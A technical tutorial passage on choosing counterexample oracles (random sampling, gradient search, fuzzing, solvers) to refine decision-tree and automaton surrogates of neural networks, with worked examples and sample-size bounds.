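# Choosing the counterexample oracle for refining surrogates of neural networks

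## What a counterexample oracle does in a refinement loop

A surrogate is a simple model that people read in place of a complicated one. The complicated model is usually a trained neural network, whose output depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, too many for a person to follow. The surrogate may be a decision tree, which sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, or a rule list, which applies the first if-then rule that fits. For sequences of symbols, it may be a finite automaton, which reads one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed set of states. An auditor can read a tree of twenty questions in a few minutes, but what she learns applies to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike.

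The usual way to build a surrogate is to run the original network on many inputs and fit a simple model to the network's outputs rather than to the true outcomes. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) does this for random forests, neural networks and control policies, using a decision tree as the surrogate each time. Most surrogates in use are what Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call empirical, meaning that they have to match the original model only on a finite set of inputs. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate faithful if it has to match on every input in some region.

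A refinement loop starts from an empirical surrogate and tries to make it faithful. It repeatedly searches for an input on which the surrogate and the network give different outputs, and corrects the surrogate there. The procedure that does the searching is the counterexample oracle, and there are four main families:

- Random sampling draws inputs from a distribution and compares the two models on each.
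- Gradient-based search, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the slope of the network's output towards a disagreement and returns to the allowed set of inputs after every step.
- Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates inputs at random and keeps those that drive the network into internal states not seen before.
- A solver takes both models as a set of constraints and computes whether any input satisfies them together with the condition that the outputs differ. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers work on logical formulas over numbers, and MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solvers on linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

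### Why agreement on a test set is not enough

The standard score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original network. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the surrogate's predictions are correct. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a network but predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate has to copy the network's mistakes too, so an input on which the surrogate is right and the network is wrong counts as a disagreement.

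A test set can overstate a surrogate's fidelity because its inputs tend to resemble those used for fitting. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to predict closing brackets in nested strings, then built compressed copies of them, which served the same purpose as surrogate trees or automata. With one layer's attention representations cut to as few as four dimensions, the copy still made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of test strings whose bracket structure had occurred in training. On strings with new structures, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than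 any in training, so a reader relying on it would have overestimated the network.

Even a high score on well-chosen inputs does not show how each model reaches its answers. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) notes that when trees are fitted to a forest's predictions, similar predictions do not imply similar decision structures. In safety work, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes, researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a readable proxy can conclude only that they found none in the proxy.

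### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and a network that computes the score

$$g(x) = x_1 - 0.5 - 20\,\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.9).$$

The network outputs class 1 when $g$ is positive and class 0 otherwise. One hidden unit passes $x_1$ through, and a second, a standard rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes the max term. The surrogate is a decision tree with a single split that outputs class 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.5.

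Where $x_1$ is at most 0.5, the score cannot be positive, because the max term only ever subtracts, and both models output class 0. Where $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, the surrogate outputs class 1, so the models disagree exactly when $g \le 0$. That can happen only where the max term is active, and there the condition reads

$$x_1 - 0.5 \;\le\; 20\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1.9) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 19x_1 + 20x_2 \;\ge\; 37.5.$$

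The line $19x_1 + 20x_2 = 37.5$ crosses the right edge of the square at $x_2 = 0.925$ and the top edge at $x_1 \approx 0.921$. The disagreements therefore fill a right triangle at the corner (1, 1), with legs of 0.075 and about 0.079 and an area of about 0.00296. If inputs are distributed uniformly over the square, fidelity is 99.7%.

By most standards that is an excellent surrogate, but anyone who reads it will conclude that $x_2$ has no effect on the decision. It does have an effect in the corner. With $x_1$ fixed at 0.98, the network outputs class 1 at $x_2 = 0.9$ and class 0 at $x_2 = 0.98$.

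### The loop, step by step

1. Fit a surrogate to a set of inputs labelled with the original network's outputs.
2. Hand the surrogate to the oracle, which searches the input domain (the set of inputs on which the two models must agree) for a disagreement.
3. If the oracle returns an input, run both models on it. Keep it as a counterexample if the outputs differ and discard it if they do not.
4. Correct the surrogate, either by adding the counterexample to the training data and refitting or by changing only the part of the surrogate that handled it.
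5. Go back to step 2 with the corrected surrogate.
6. Stop when the oracle finds nothing, or when the budget of time or queries runs out. A query is one evaluation of the original network on one input.

The pattern comes from program synthesis, where it goes by the name of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe it as a dialogue between a learner and an oracle, and they point to a difference from ordinary machine learning. There, the source of examples is part of the problem as given. In synthesis the engineer designs the oracle, and its design is part of the solution. (Readers of the wider literature should watch the word. In work on "oracle coaching", such as *Interpreting Random Forests*, the oracle is the black-box model itself.)

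Suppose that in the example the oracle returns the point (0.98, 0.98). The surrogate outputs class 1, but the network's score is $0.48 - 20 \times 0.06 = -0.72$, which gives class 0, so the point is a counterexample. One good correction adds two questions to the tree so that it outputs class 0 when both $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceed 0.962. That box lies inside the triangle and removes about half of it, which raises uniform fidelity to about 99.85%. A cruder correction outputs class 0 whenever $x_1$ exceeds 0.97. It fixes the same point but lowers fidelity to about 97.1%, because it introduces errors in a long strip of the square where the surrogate had been right. A counterexample shows the learner one point where the surrogate is wrong, but the learner has to guess how far the error extends or find out with more queries.

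The loop is still used outside the study of neural networks. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) used it to have a language model learn regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings). Their oracle compared each candidate with the target exactly and drew its counterexamples from the strings that only one of the two accepts. Compared with standard prompting, their full system raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. The language model sometimes proposed expressions that failed on counterexamples it already had, so the researchers added an inner check against all the examples accumulated so far, which is a sensible precaution with any learner that does not fit its data exactly. An exact oracle was readily available to them because off-the-shelf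 software can efficiently decide whether two regular expressions are equivalent. Nothing comparable exists for a tree and a large neural network, so refining a tree surrogate requires a deliberate choice of oracle.

### Three measures of disagreement

Before an oracle can search for different outputs, we must define "different". Here $f_i(x)$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $s_i(x)$ is the surrogate's. Three definitions are common.

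The models may pick a different top class:

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_i s_i(x).$$

Their outputs may lie further apart than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, under some measure of distance:

$$\lVert f(x) - s(x) \rVert > \varepsilon.$$

Or they may pick a different top class while the network's own choice, $k$, leads every rival by at least a margin $m$:

$$k = \arg\max_i f_i(x) \neq \arg\max_i s_i(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_k(x) - \max_{j \neq k} f_j(x) \ge m.$$

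All three come from work on proving two networks equivalent, and they carry over to surrogates because they refer only to outputs. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, recommend the $\varepsilon$ version for regression and the top-class version for classification. The margin version follows Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), who in *Revisiting Differential Verification* require the second model to match the first wherever the first gives its chosen class a probability of at least $\delta$. With two classes, that amounts to a margin of $\ln(\delta/(1-\delta))$ between the scores. They introduced this version because they were comparing networks with pruned copies, and pruning always changes some behaviour, so top-class agreement over a large region is typically impossible to prove.

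The measures can disagree about the same pair of models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that a small change near a decision boundary can flip the answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves it unchanged. The running example shows how much this disagreement matters. We can apply the $\varepsilon$ measure by giving the surrogate the score $x_1 - 0.5$, and the margin by reading $g$ as the lead of class 1 over class 0.

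| Measure | Where the models disagree | Share of the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| Different top class | $19x_1 + 20x_2 \ge 37.5$ | 0.296% |
| Outputs more than 0.1 apart | $x_1 + x_2 > 1.905$ | 0.451% |
| Outputs more than 1 apart | $x_1 + x_2 > 1.95$ | 0.125% |
| Different top class, margin at least 1 | $19x_1 + 20x_2 \ge 38.5$ | 0.033% |
| Different top class, margin above 1.5 | nowhere | 0 |

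A tolerance of 0.1 returns inputs on which both models output the same class, while a tolerance of 1 misses more than half of the inputs on which their classes differ. The network's confidence in class 0 never exceeds about 82% in the triangle, so a check that requires agreement only where the network is at least 90% confident finds no counterexamples to the one-question tree.

The choice also determines whether the loop can end. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes and no finite tree can exactly match the triangle's slanted edge. Under the top-class measure, a small region of disagreement always remains, and an oracle that can find it will keep returning counterexamples forever. Any positive margin removes the problem, because a finite tree's stepped boundary can fit within the band where the network is nearly undecided. For trees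 on continuous inputs, a small margin is often the sensible default, unless the auditor cares about borderline decisions.

### Fixing the input domain and the reference distribution

The input domain and the reference distribution must also be chosen before the oracle. The input domain determines which inputs count, and the reference distribution, a probability distribution over inputs, determines how much each of them counts towards fidelity.

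Both can change how good the surrogate in the example is, even if neither model changes. If the two features are shares of a budget and cannot sum to more than 1.9, the triangle lies outside the domain and the surrogate is perfect. If half of all real inputs are spread uniformly over the small square where both features exceed 0.9, fidelity is about 85%, because the triangle covers almost 30% of that square.

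Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, gives the general formula. Split the inputs into regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, and the overall disagreement under a distribution $\mu$ is a weighted average of the regional ones:

$$D_\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)}.$$

An average can hide a large error in a region that carries little weight. Burger fitted simple logistic surrogates around 50 points near a small network's decision boundary and measured the squared difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. It averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of each point but 0.1094 close to the point itself, where the surrogate was supposed to explain the network. Burger also added random noise to records from a census dataset, and about 73% of the resulting variations broke a physical constraint, for instance by giving someone a negative capital gain.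 Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. An oracle that searches a carelessly defined domain will return counterexamples of this kind, and the learner will then spend its limited complexity on fitting impossible records. Vidal and Ferry describe a remedy, which is to demand exact agreement only on plausible inputs, but someone still has to define which inputs are plausible.

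*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds these choices into a general account of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. On this account every explanation of a network is a surrogate model, fitted for a task with three parts: a distribution $\mu$ over the questions it should answer, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible surrogates, and a discrepancy measure $D$ between the surrogate's answer and the true one. The quality of a surrogate $e$ is its expected error,

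$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\, D(\text{true answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q) \,\big].$$

The questions may concern the network's internal parts, but in a refinement loop each has the form "what does the network output on $x$?". Then $\mu$ is the reference distribution, and $\mathcal{E}$ might be the trees with at most ten leaves. If $D$ is 1 when the surrogate's top class differs from the network's and 0 otherwise, $L_\mu$ is one minus fidelity. On this account, no choice of the three parts is correct apart from a purpose, but once someone has fixed them, which surrogate is best becomes an objective question. The account therefore requires researchers to declare their choice, because otherwise they can pick a task that favours the explanation they already like.

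This account also explains why a narrow distribution is dangerous. When some admissible surrogate answers every question exactly, removing questions may let more surrogates score perfectly but cannot rule any out. If the reference distribution never reaches the corner of the square, the one-question tree and the tree with the corner box both score perfectly, and more data from that distribution will not distinguish them.

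The triangle barely changes the average $L_\mu$ under uniform inputs, but a search needs to find only one point in it to refute the claim that the models agree throughout the square. The reference distribution therefore matters most for typical behaviour, and the domain for rare failures.

Settling both first matters in practice because the oracles take them in different forms. Sampling needs a distribution to draw from. PGD needs a set onto which it can project points that fall outside it, and fuzzing needs starting inputs and mutations that keep them valid. A solver needs the domain as explicit constraints, which are easy to write for "each feature between 0 and 1" but infeasible for "realistic photographs".

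### Real counterexamples and complete searches

An oracle can fail by returning an input on which the network and surrogate agree, or by returning nothing when they disagree on some input. The first failure takes little compute to catch.

False counterexamples come mostly from methods that analyze an approximation of the network. Some verifiers replace each ReLU with a looser shape that is easier to compute with but allows outputs the network never produces. In the running example, such a method might return (0.95, 0.96), where the network's true score is 0.25 and both models output class 1. Rounding can also produce false counterexamples, since a solver may use exact arithmetic while the network runs in floating point. Step 3 of the loop catches both kinds by evaluating each model once. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used the same check in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks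 Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their oracle compared a candidate automaton with a coarse abstraction of the network and, whenever the two differed, ran the network to determine which was wrong. Every counterexample they passed to the learner was therefore real. They noted, however, that agreement between the automaton and the abstraction does not prove that the automaton matches the network.

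When an oracle finds no counterexample, no single evaluation can confirm that the candidate is correct. Jha and Seshia distinguish two kinds of oracle query. In a counterexample query, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one. In a correctness query, it must return one whenever the candidate is wrong, so an empty answer proves the candidate correct. An oracle is complete if it can answer correctness queries given enough time. Some learning algorithms assume a complete oracle, including Angluin's L\*, the method for learning automata that Weiss and colleagues used. However, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) calls correctness queries generally intractable for neural networks.

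The four families stand as follows:

- When random sampling finds nothing, the user can put an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the probability of disagreement under the sampling distribution, but cannot conclude that it is zero.
- When PGD finds nothing, the user knows only that no path from the chosen starting points ended in a disagreement.
- When coverage-guided fuzzing finds nothing, the user knows that none of the mutated inputs was a disagreement, however many internal states those inputs reached.
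- When an SMT or MILP solver finishes on an exact encoding of both models and finds nothing, no disagreement exists in the domain.

A solver's guarantee is hard to compute, since the problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and it is also limited in scope. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used solvers to compare small pieces of language models with short symbolic programs, and stated the domain as part of each claim. The largest of these proofs covers 1,280 fixed prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample just outside them. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so the version of the network that runs on a computer has to be tested separately.

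A verifier can also finish with neither a counterexample nor a proof. When Somani retrained one small model and checked whether its decisions survived slight perturbations, the verifier returned "unknown" on both tasks because its proof method failed on 64 of the 128 inputs in each. It found no actual violations. A solver that runs out of time is equally inconclusive, and a refinement loop that stops at that point has stopped because its budget ran out.

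## Drawing random inputs

The simplest oracle compares the two models on one random input after another, returns the first input on which they disagree, and stops after a set number of draws if it finds none. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proposed this kind of test as a substitute for an exact equivalence check. The user has to choose the maximum number of draws and the distribution to draw from.

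### How many draws a check needs

Fix a sampling distribution $D$, a tolerated share of disagreement $\varepsilon$, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. Suppose the current surrogate is bad, meaning that it disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs under $D$. A single draw then misses the disagreements with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability below

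$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \;\le\; e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

If the loop made only one check, we could set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for the number of draws. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that gives 300.

But the loop makes many checks, and each one is another chance for a bad surrogate to slip through. With a 5% risk at each of ten checks, the overall risk can reach 40%. The usual remedy is to allow the $i$-th check a risk of only $\delta/2^i$. The risks $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \delta/8 + \dots$ sum to $\delta$, so the total stays within the limit however long the loop runs. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon n} = \delta/2^i$ and solving for $n$ gives

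$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right).$$

The term $i \ln 2$ is needed because the number of checks isn't known in advance. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it raises the maximum number of draws by about 69 each round, from 369 in the first check to 993 in the tenth. A check ends early if it finds a disagreement.

Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018) give the full derivation in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, but their procedure rounds $\ln 2$ up to 1, which raises the tenth check to 1,300 draws. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, apply the formula unchanged to transformers. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, suggest giving each check the same risk, $\delta/B$, which may be preferable if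 the loop can be capped at $B$ checks. Ten checks then take 530 draws each, or at most 5,300 in total, compared with 6,813 under the halving scheme.

The derivation requires drawing new inputs at every check. The learner has already fitted the surrogate to the old inputs, so agreement on them is very weak evidence that the surrogate matches the network.

### Sampling on the running example

The network and the one-question tree from the previous section disagree on a small triangle that covers 0.296% of the unit square. Uniform sampling needs about 338 draws on average to hit the triangle, and about 1,011 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. The first check makes 369 draws, so it has a 33% chance of missing the triangle and accepting the tree.

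Passing this tree would not break the guarantee, which allows up to 1% disagreement at $\varepsilon = 0.01$; the tree has 0.3%. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would help: at 0.0025 the first check takes 1,476 draws and passes the tree only about 1.3% of the time. But nobody knows the size of the triangle beforehand.

If the learner makes the careful correction from the previous section, the small box in the corner, random sampling takes about 659 draws on average to find the next counterexample, and the second check, which makes 439 draws, has a 51% chance of passing the corrected tree. If the learner makes the crude correction, the long strip, sampling finds a new error within about 34 draws on average, so it is a good safeguard against a learner that overcorrects.

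The picture gets much worse with more features. Take $d$ features, each between 0 and 1, and the network

$$g(x) = x_1 - 0.5 - 20\,\max\big(0,\; x_1 + \dots + x_d - (d - 0.1)\big).$$

The hidden unit is active only where the shortfalls $1 - x_i$ add up to less than 0.1. This region, at a corner of the cube, has volume $0.1^d/d!$, which is 0.005 for $d = 2$ and about $2.8 \times 10^{-17}$ for $d = 10$. In ten dimensions, the disagreements fill about 6% of the region, so uniform sampling at a million queries a second would take about 19,000 years on average to find the first one. The disagreement at the corner point itself is equally strong in any number of dimensions, because the score there is always $-1.5$.

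### What a passed check guarantees

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draws, the loop does not accept a surrogate that disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs under $D$. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) separates two concessions behind such guarantees. The first replaces agreement on every input with a small probability of disagreement under some population of inputs. The second replaces that probability, which nobody can compute directly, with agreement on a finite sample.

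The guarantee therefore concerns an average. It does not limit how large any single error can be, and the errors may be concentrated in one place, such as the branch of a tree that an auditor cares about most.

It also holds only for $D$. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely under a new distribution as under $D$, disagreement under the new one is at most $c\varepsilon$, but $c$ can be large. In the running example, moving half the inputs into the small corner square makes every point there about 50 times as likely as under uniform sampling, so for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the upper bound on disagreement rises to about 50%.

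Zuurmond's bachelor's thesis, *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* (2024), shows a small error getting through in practice. It used the formula, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, to extract automata from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. One network had learned to accept strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. After a digit out of order, the first extracted automaton returned to its starting state instead of rejecting the string. This error affected 24 of 8,928 test strings, and the automaton passed the check. In 119 of 200 repetitions, the extracted automaton matched the intended language. Zuurmond reports that lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 removed the error from every run. The formula would suggest a smaller improvement, since the change adds only 161 draws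 per check.

The strict check also has a practical problem, because it rejects a surrogate over a single disagreement. A ten-leaf tree may never exceed 97% fidelity to a complicated network, and at that fidelity it has almost no chance of getting through 369 draws without a disagreement, so the loop would run until its budget ran out. Hong and colleagues, who extract automata with a small numerical memory from LSTMs and transformers, allow some disagreements. They draw 600 fresh inputs, accept the automaton if it disagrees on at most 30 (and passes a separate test of its stability), and conclude with 95% confidence that fidelity is at least 90%. The strict check needs only 30 draws for the same conclusion, but it would reject a surrogate with 95% fidelity about four times in five. For small, readable surrogates, the tolerant check is usually more sensible.

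### What sampling finds, and why people use it

Sampling finds disagreements in proportion to their probability. If one kind of error has probability 2% under $D$ and another 0.02%, the first counterexample is of the common kind 99 times out of 100. The loop therefore repairs common errors early, and each repair makes the next counterexample rarer, so finding it takes more samples. This order is reasonable for a surrogate that only has to describe typical behaviour.

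Drawing random inputs doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it works on a model behind a commercial interface. It also works for any surrogate that can produce an output. The draws are independent, so many machines can run them in parallel.

Sampling also provides an estimate of fidelity, which the other oracles do not provide by themselves. If the oracle completes all its draws instead of stopping at the first disagreement, the share of agreements is an unbiased estimate of fidelity under $D$. Precision is expensive, however. To keep the estimate from being off by more than a margin $t$ in one direction, except with probability $\eta$, Hoeffding's inequality asks for

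$$n \ge \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

Borchmann and colleagues estimated the quality of their extracted rules with $t = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.001$, which required about 35,000 samples. Measuring fidelity to within a percentage point takes far more samples than looking for one disagreement.

### Choosing the distribution

The most direct choice is to draw from stored data. If the data represent the inputs the network will meet, the guarantee applies to the reference distribution itself. But the data can run out, since ten checks at the settings above may use 6,813 fresh inputs and many tables of medical records hold only a few hundred rows. Reusing rows weakens the guarantee, and stored data contain few unusual inputs.

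Uniform sampling can supply any number of inputs and gives every part of the domain equal weight. With many features, though, nearly all the draws are combinations that would never occur, and they cover little of a corner, as the ten-dimensional example shows. Sampling sequences also requires a distribution over lengths. Zuurmond describes a common scheme that draws the length from an exponential distribution and each symbol uniformly, and points out that if the network treats strings of certain long lengths differently, the learner may never receive one. Weiss and colleagues found a related failure of random sampling on balanced parentheses.

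A density fitted to the data is a compromise. It supplies unlimited new inputs that resemble real ones, but any guarantee then applies to the fitted density rather than to the distribution of real inputs. If the density wrongly gives almost no weight to some group of real inputs, the oracle will rarely test that group.

All three choices draw from the whole domain at once. With a decision tree, one can also draw separately inside each leaf region, the box of inputs that reach one leaf. After the careful correction, the tree in the running example has four leaves. Uniform draws over the square take 659 attempts on average to find the next disagreement. Dividing the draws equally among the leaves reduces this to about 187, because one thin leaf contains almost half of the remaining disagreements.

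### Sampling inside leaf regions

The idea dates back to TREPAN, the algorithm introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996). A conventional tree learner divides its training data at every split, so it has only a handful of examples for choosing the lower splits. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs that satisfy the tests on the path to a node and using the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split.

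TREPAN also decides where to work next. For each node $n$ it estimates the fraction of inputs that reach the node and the tree's fidelity there, and it expands the node with the largest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big).$$

TREPAN next expands the node that contributes most to the overall disagreement between the tree and the network. Before leaving a node as a leaf, it keeps querying the network until there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching that node belong to one class, or until the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments. A split can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which makes trees shorter but slower to read.

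Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four datasets and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard learner trained directly on the data.

| Dataset | Fidelity of TREPAN tree to network | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

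The fidelity figures come from test examples in the original data, so they describe typical inputs. The sampler was crude because it modelled each feature separately and drew the values independently. This ignores correlations between features and can generate a patient whose measurements would never occur together.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved this part by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, with independent features inside each component. Together, the components can represent correlations between features, which a single component cannot. The mixture also allows exact sampling from a leaf. To draw from the leaf's box, the algorithm reweights each component by the probability it assigns to the box, picks a component, and then draws each feature from a Gaussian cut off at the sides of the box.

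The obvious alternative, rejection sampling, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that fall outside the leaf. If a leaf receives one input in 10,000, a million draws yield only about 100 examples there. Bastani and colleagues compared their method with "born-again trees", an earlier algorithm that used rejection sampling, and found that the earlier algorithm could not generate enough new points at the deeper levels of the tree.

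Their trees were also more faithful than those of CART, another standard learner, on every problem they tried. For neural networks the margins were modest. The F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) against the network's outputs were 0.956 for their trees and 0.949 for CART on breast cancer data, 0.997 and 0.964 on dermatology data, and 0.842 and 0.820 on prostate cancer data. The gain in stability was larger. When the researchers extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 2,000 samples per split, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes were identical between any two trees, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples the figures were 67% and 25%. Stability matters because an auditor can learn little about the network from a question that changes from one extraction to the next.

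Both algorithms use the draws to choose splits rather than to give a learner individual counterexamples. The same sampler can serve as an oracle, but the sample-size formula needs adjusting because draws made inside leaves no longer follow $D$. One solution is to run a separate check in each of the $L$ leaves, with draws from $D$ restricted to that leaf and a risk of $\delta/(L\,2^i)$ for each check. If every leaf passes, disagreement is at most $\varepsilon$ in each leaf and therefore overall, with the same confidence as before. This takes more than $L$ times as many draws, but it gives a guarantee for each rule in the tree, including those that apply to few inputs.

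### Extracting rules from language models

Random sampling has also replaced exact checks in work on language models. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) extracted Horn rules from two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in a missing word. A Horn rule is an if-then rule whose condition is a list of facts that must all hold and whose conclusion is a single fact or a contradiction. The researchers built sentences from a birth period, a continent and an occupation, and recorded whether the model filled in "he" or "she".

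Their learner was a version of Angluin's algorithm for Horn rules, which, like L\*, assumes a complete oracle. Such an oracle would generally have to classify every possible input here, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Blum and colleagues instead generated a random batch at each check and returned any misclassified example as a counterexample. They stopped the learner after 50, 100 or 200 checks and repeated each experiment ten times. With 200 checks, every run on every model produced rules meaning that a nurse is not male and that a footballer, banker, priest or mathematician is not female. A run on the smaller models took about one hour with 50 checks and 13 hours with 200.

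The cap on the number of checks kept the running time down but removed the experiment's guarantee, since a loop that stops at a cap has not passed a check. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. They return to the same models with TREPAC, an algorithm that extracts decision trees with a guarantee. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the general name for guarantees with an $\varepsilon$ and a $\delta$. The trees confirmed the earlier finding, and the most frequent rule again linked nurses with "she".

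TREPAC uses the same sample to fit the tree and to certify it, so the sample must be large enough for the guarantee to hold for every tree the learner might have chosen. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it ranged from 124 to 546 draws, depending on the size of the tree and the number of errors allowed. A single check on fresh inputs would need 12 draws for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, provided the finished tree made no errors on them. A guarantee of 80% fidelity is weak, and it was unnecessary here because the template yields only 360 different sentences, fewer than the largest samples contained. Querying the model once on each sentence would have given the tree's exact fidelity.

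## Searching along gradients

When a random draw turns up no disagreement, the sampler doesn't use that result to choose the next draw. Most neural networks are differentiable, so at any input the user can also compute the gradient of a chosen quantity, the direction in which it grows fastest. Computing one gradient takes roughly as much compute as two or three queries. Gradient-based search follows the gradient of a measure of disagreement. The standard method, PGD, comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network misclassify them.

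### The procedure

1. Choose an objective $J(x)$ that grows as the two models' outputs move apart.
2. Pick a starting point, either a stored input or a random one.
3. Compute the gradient of $J$ and take a step of size $\alpha$ along it.
4. If the step has left the input domain, move to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the models disagree or the run reaches its step limit.
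6. If the run fails, restart from another point.
7. Run both models on the final input, after any rounding, and return it only if their outputs differ.

Steps 3 and 4 together make up the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x^t + \alpha \nabla J(x^t)\big),$$

where $\Pi_X$ is the projection onto the domain $X$. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, apply the same update to convex sets, which are easy to project onto. If the domain only sets a minimum and a maximum for each feature, projecting means clipping each feature to its range.

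### Objectives for a differentiable surrogate

Suppose first that the surrogate is differentiable too, like a linear model. Define the network's margin for class $k$ as its lead over the best rival,

$$m^f_k(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{j \neq k} f_j(x),$$

and define $m^s_k$ in the same way for the surrogate. If both models pick class $k$ at the starting point, a natural objective is the difference of margins, $J = m^f_k - m^s_k$. It can grow without producing a disagreement, however. With margins of 10 and 1, $J$ is 9 and both models still pick $k$. A stricter objective is

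$$J(x) = \min\big(m^f_k(x),\, -m^s_k(x)\big),$$

which is positive exactly when the network picks $k$ and the surrogate prefers another class. Swapping the two models covers the opposite case.

Maximizing a divergence between the outputs avoids having to choose a class. The most common divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the network's and the surrogate's class probabilities. Its gradient shrinks as the surrogate gets closer to the network, so the search weakens as disagreements become rare. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, where they trained a copy of an image classifier on inputs that maximize disagreement. The copy reached 76.7% accuracy with KL divergence and 88.1% with the sum of absolute differences between logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities.

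KL divergence can also highlight inputs on which both models are merely unsure. When scoring the words on which two language models differ, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) avoids this by dividing the divergence by the sum of the models' entropies, which measure their uncertainty.

When the surrogate is also a network, the objective has to include both models, because an input that fools one network often fools a similar one in the same way. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which only 18 of 10,000 ordinary adversarial examples made two models disagree.

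If the user can't access the network's weights, they can estimate the gradient from outputs alone by changing the input slightly and measuring how $J$ changes. For a table with 20 features, changing each feature in turn takes 21 queries per step. Images would need too many queries, so Truong and colleagues changed all the pixels at once in a random direction. A single direction per step gives a very crude estimate, but their copy reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries, compared with 20 million when they averaged ten directions. The direction did have to increase $J$, because when they reversed its sign at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

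### Attacking a tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output is constant inside each leaf region and jumps at the borders. But the constant output also makes the problem simpler. In a leaf that outputs class $c$ for every input in a box $B$, a disagreement is any point of $B$ where the network picks a different class. The oracle can therefore ignore the tree and attack the network alone:

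$$\text{minimize } \; m^f_c(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x) \quad \text{over } x \in B.$$

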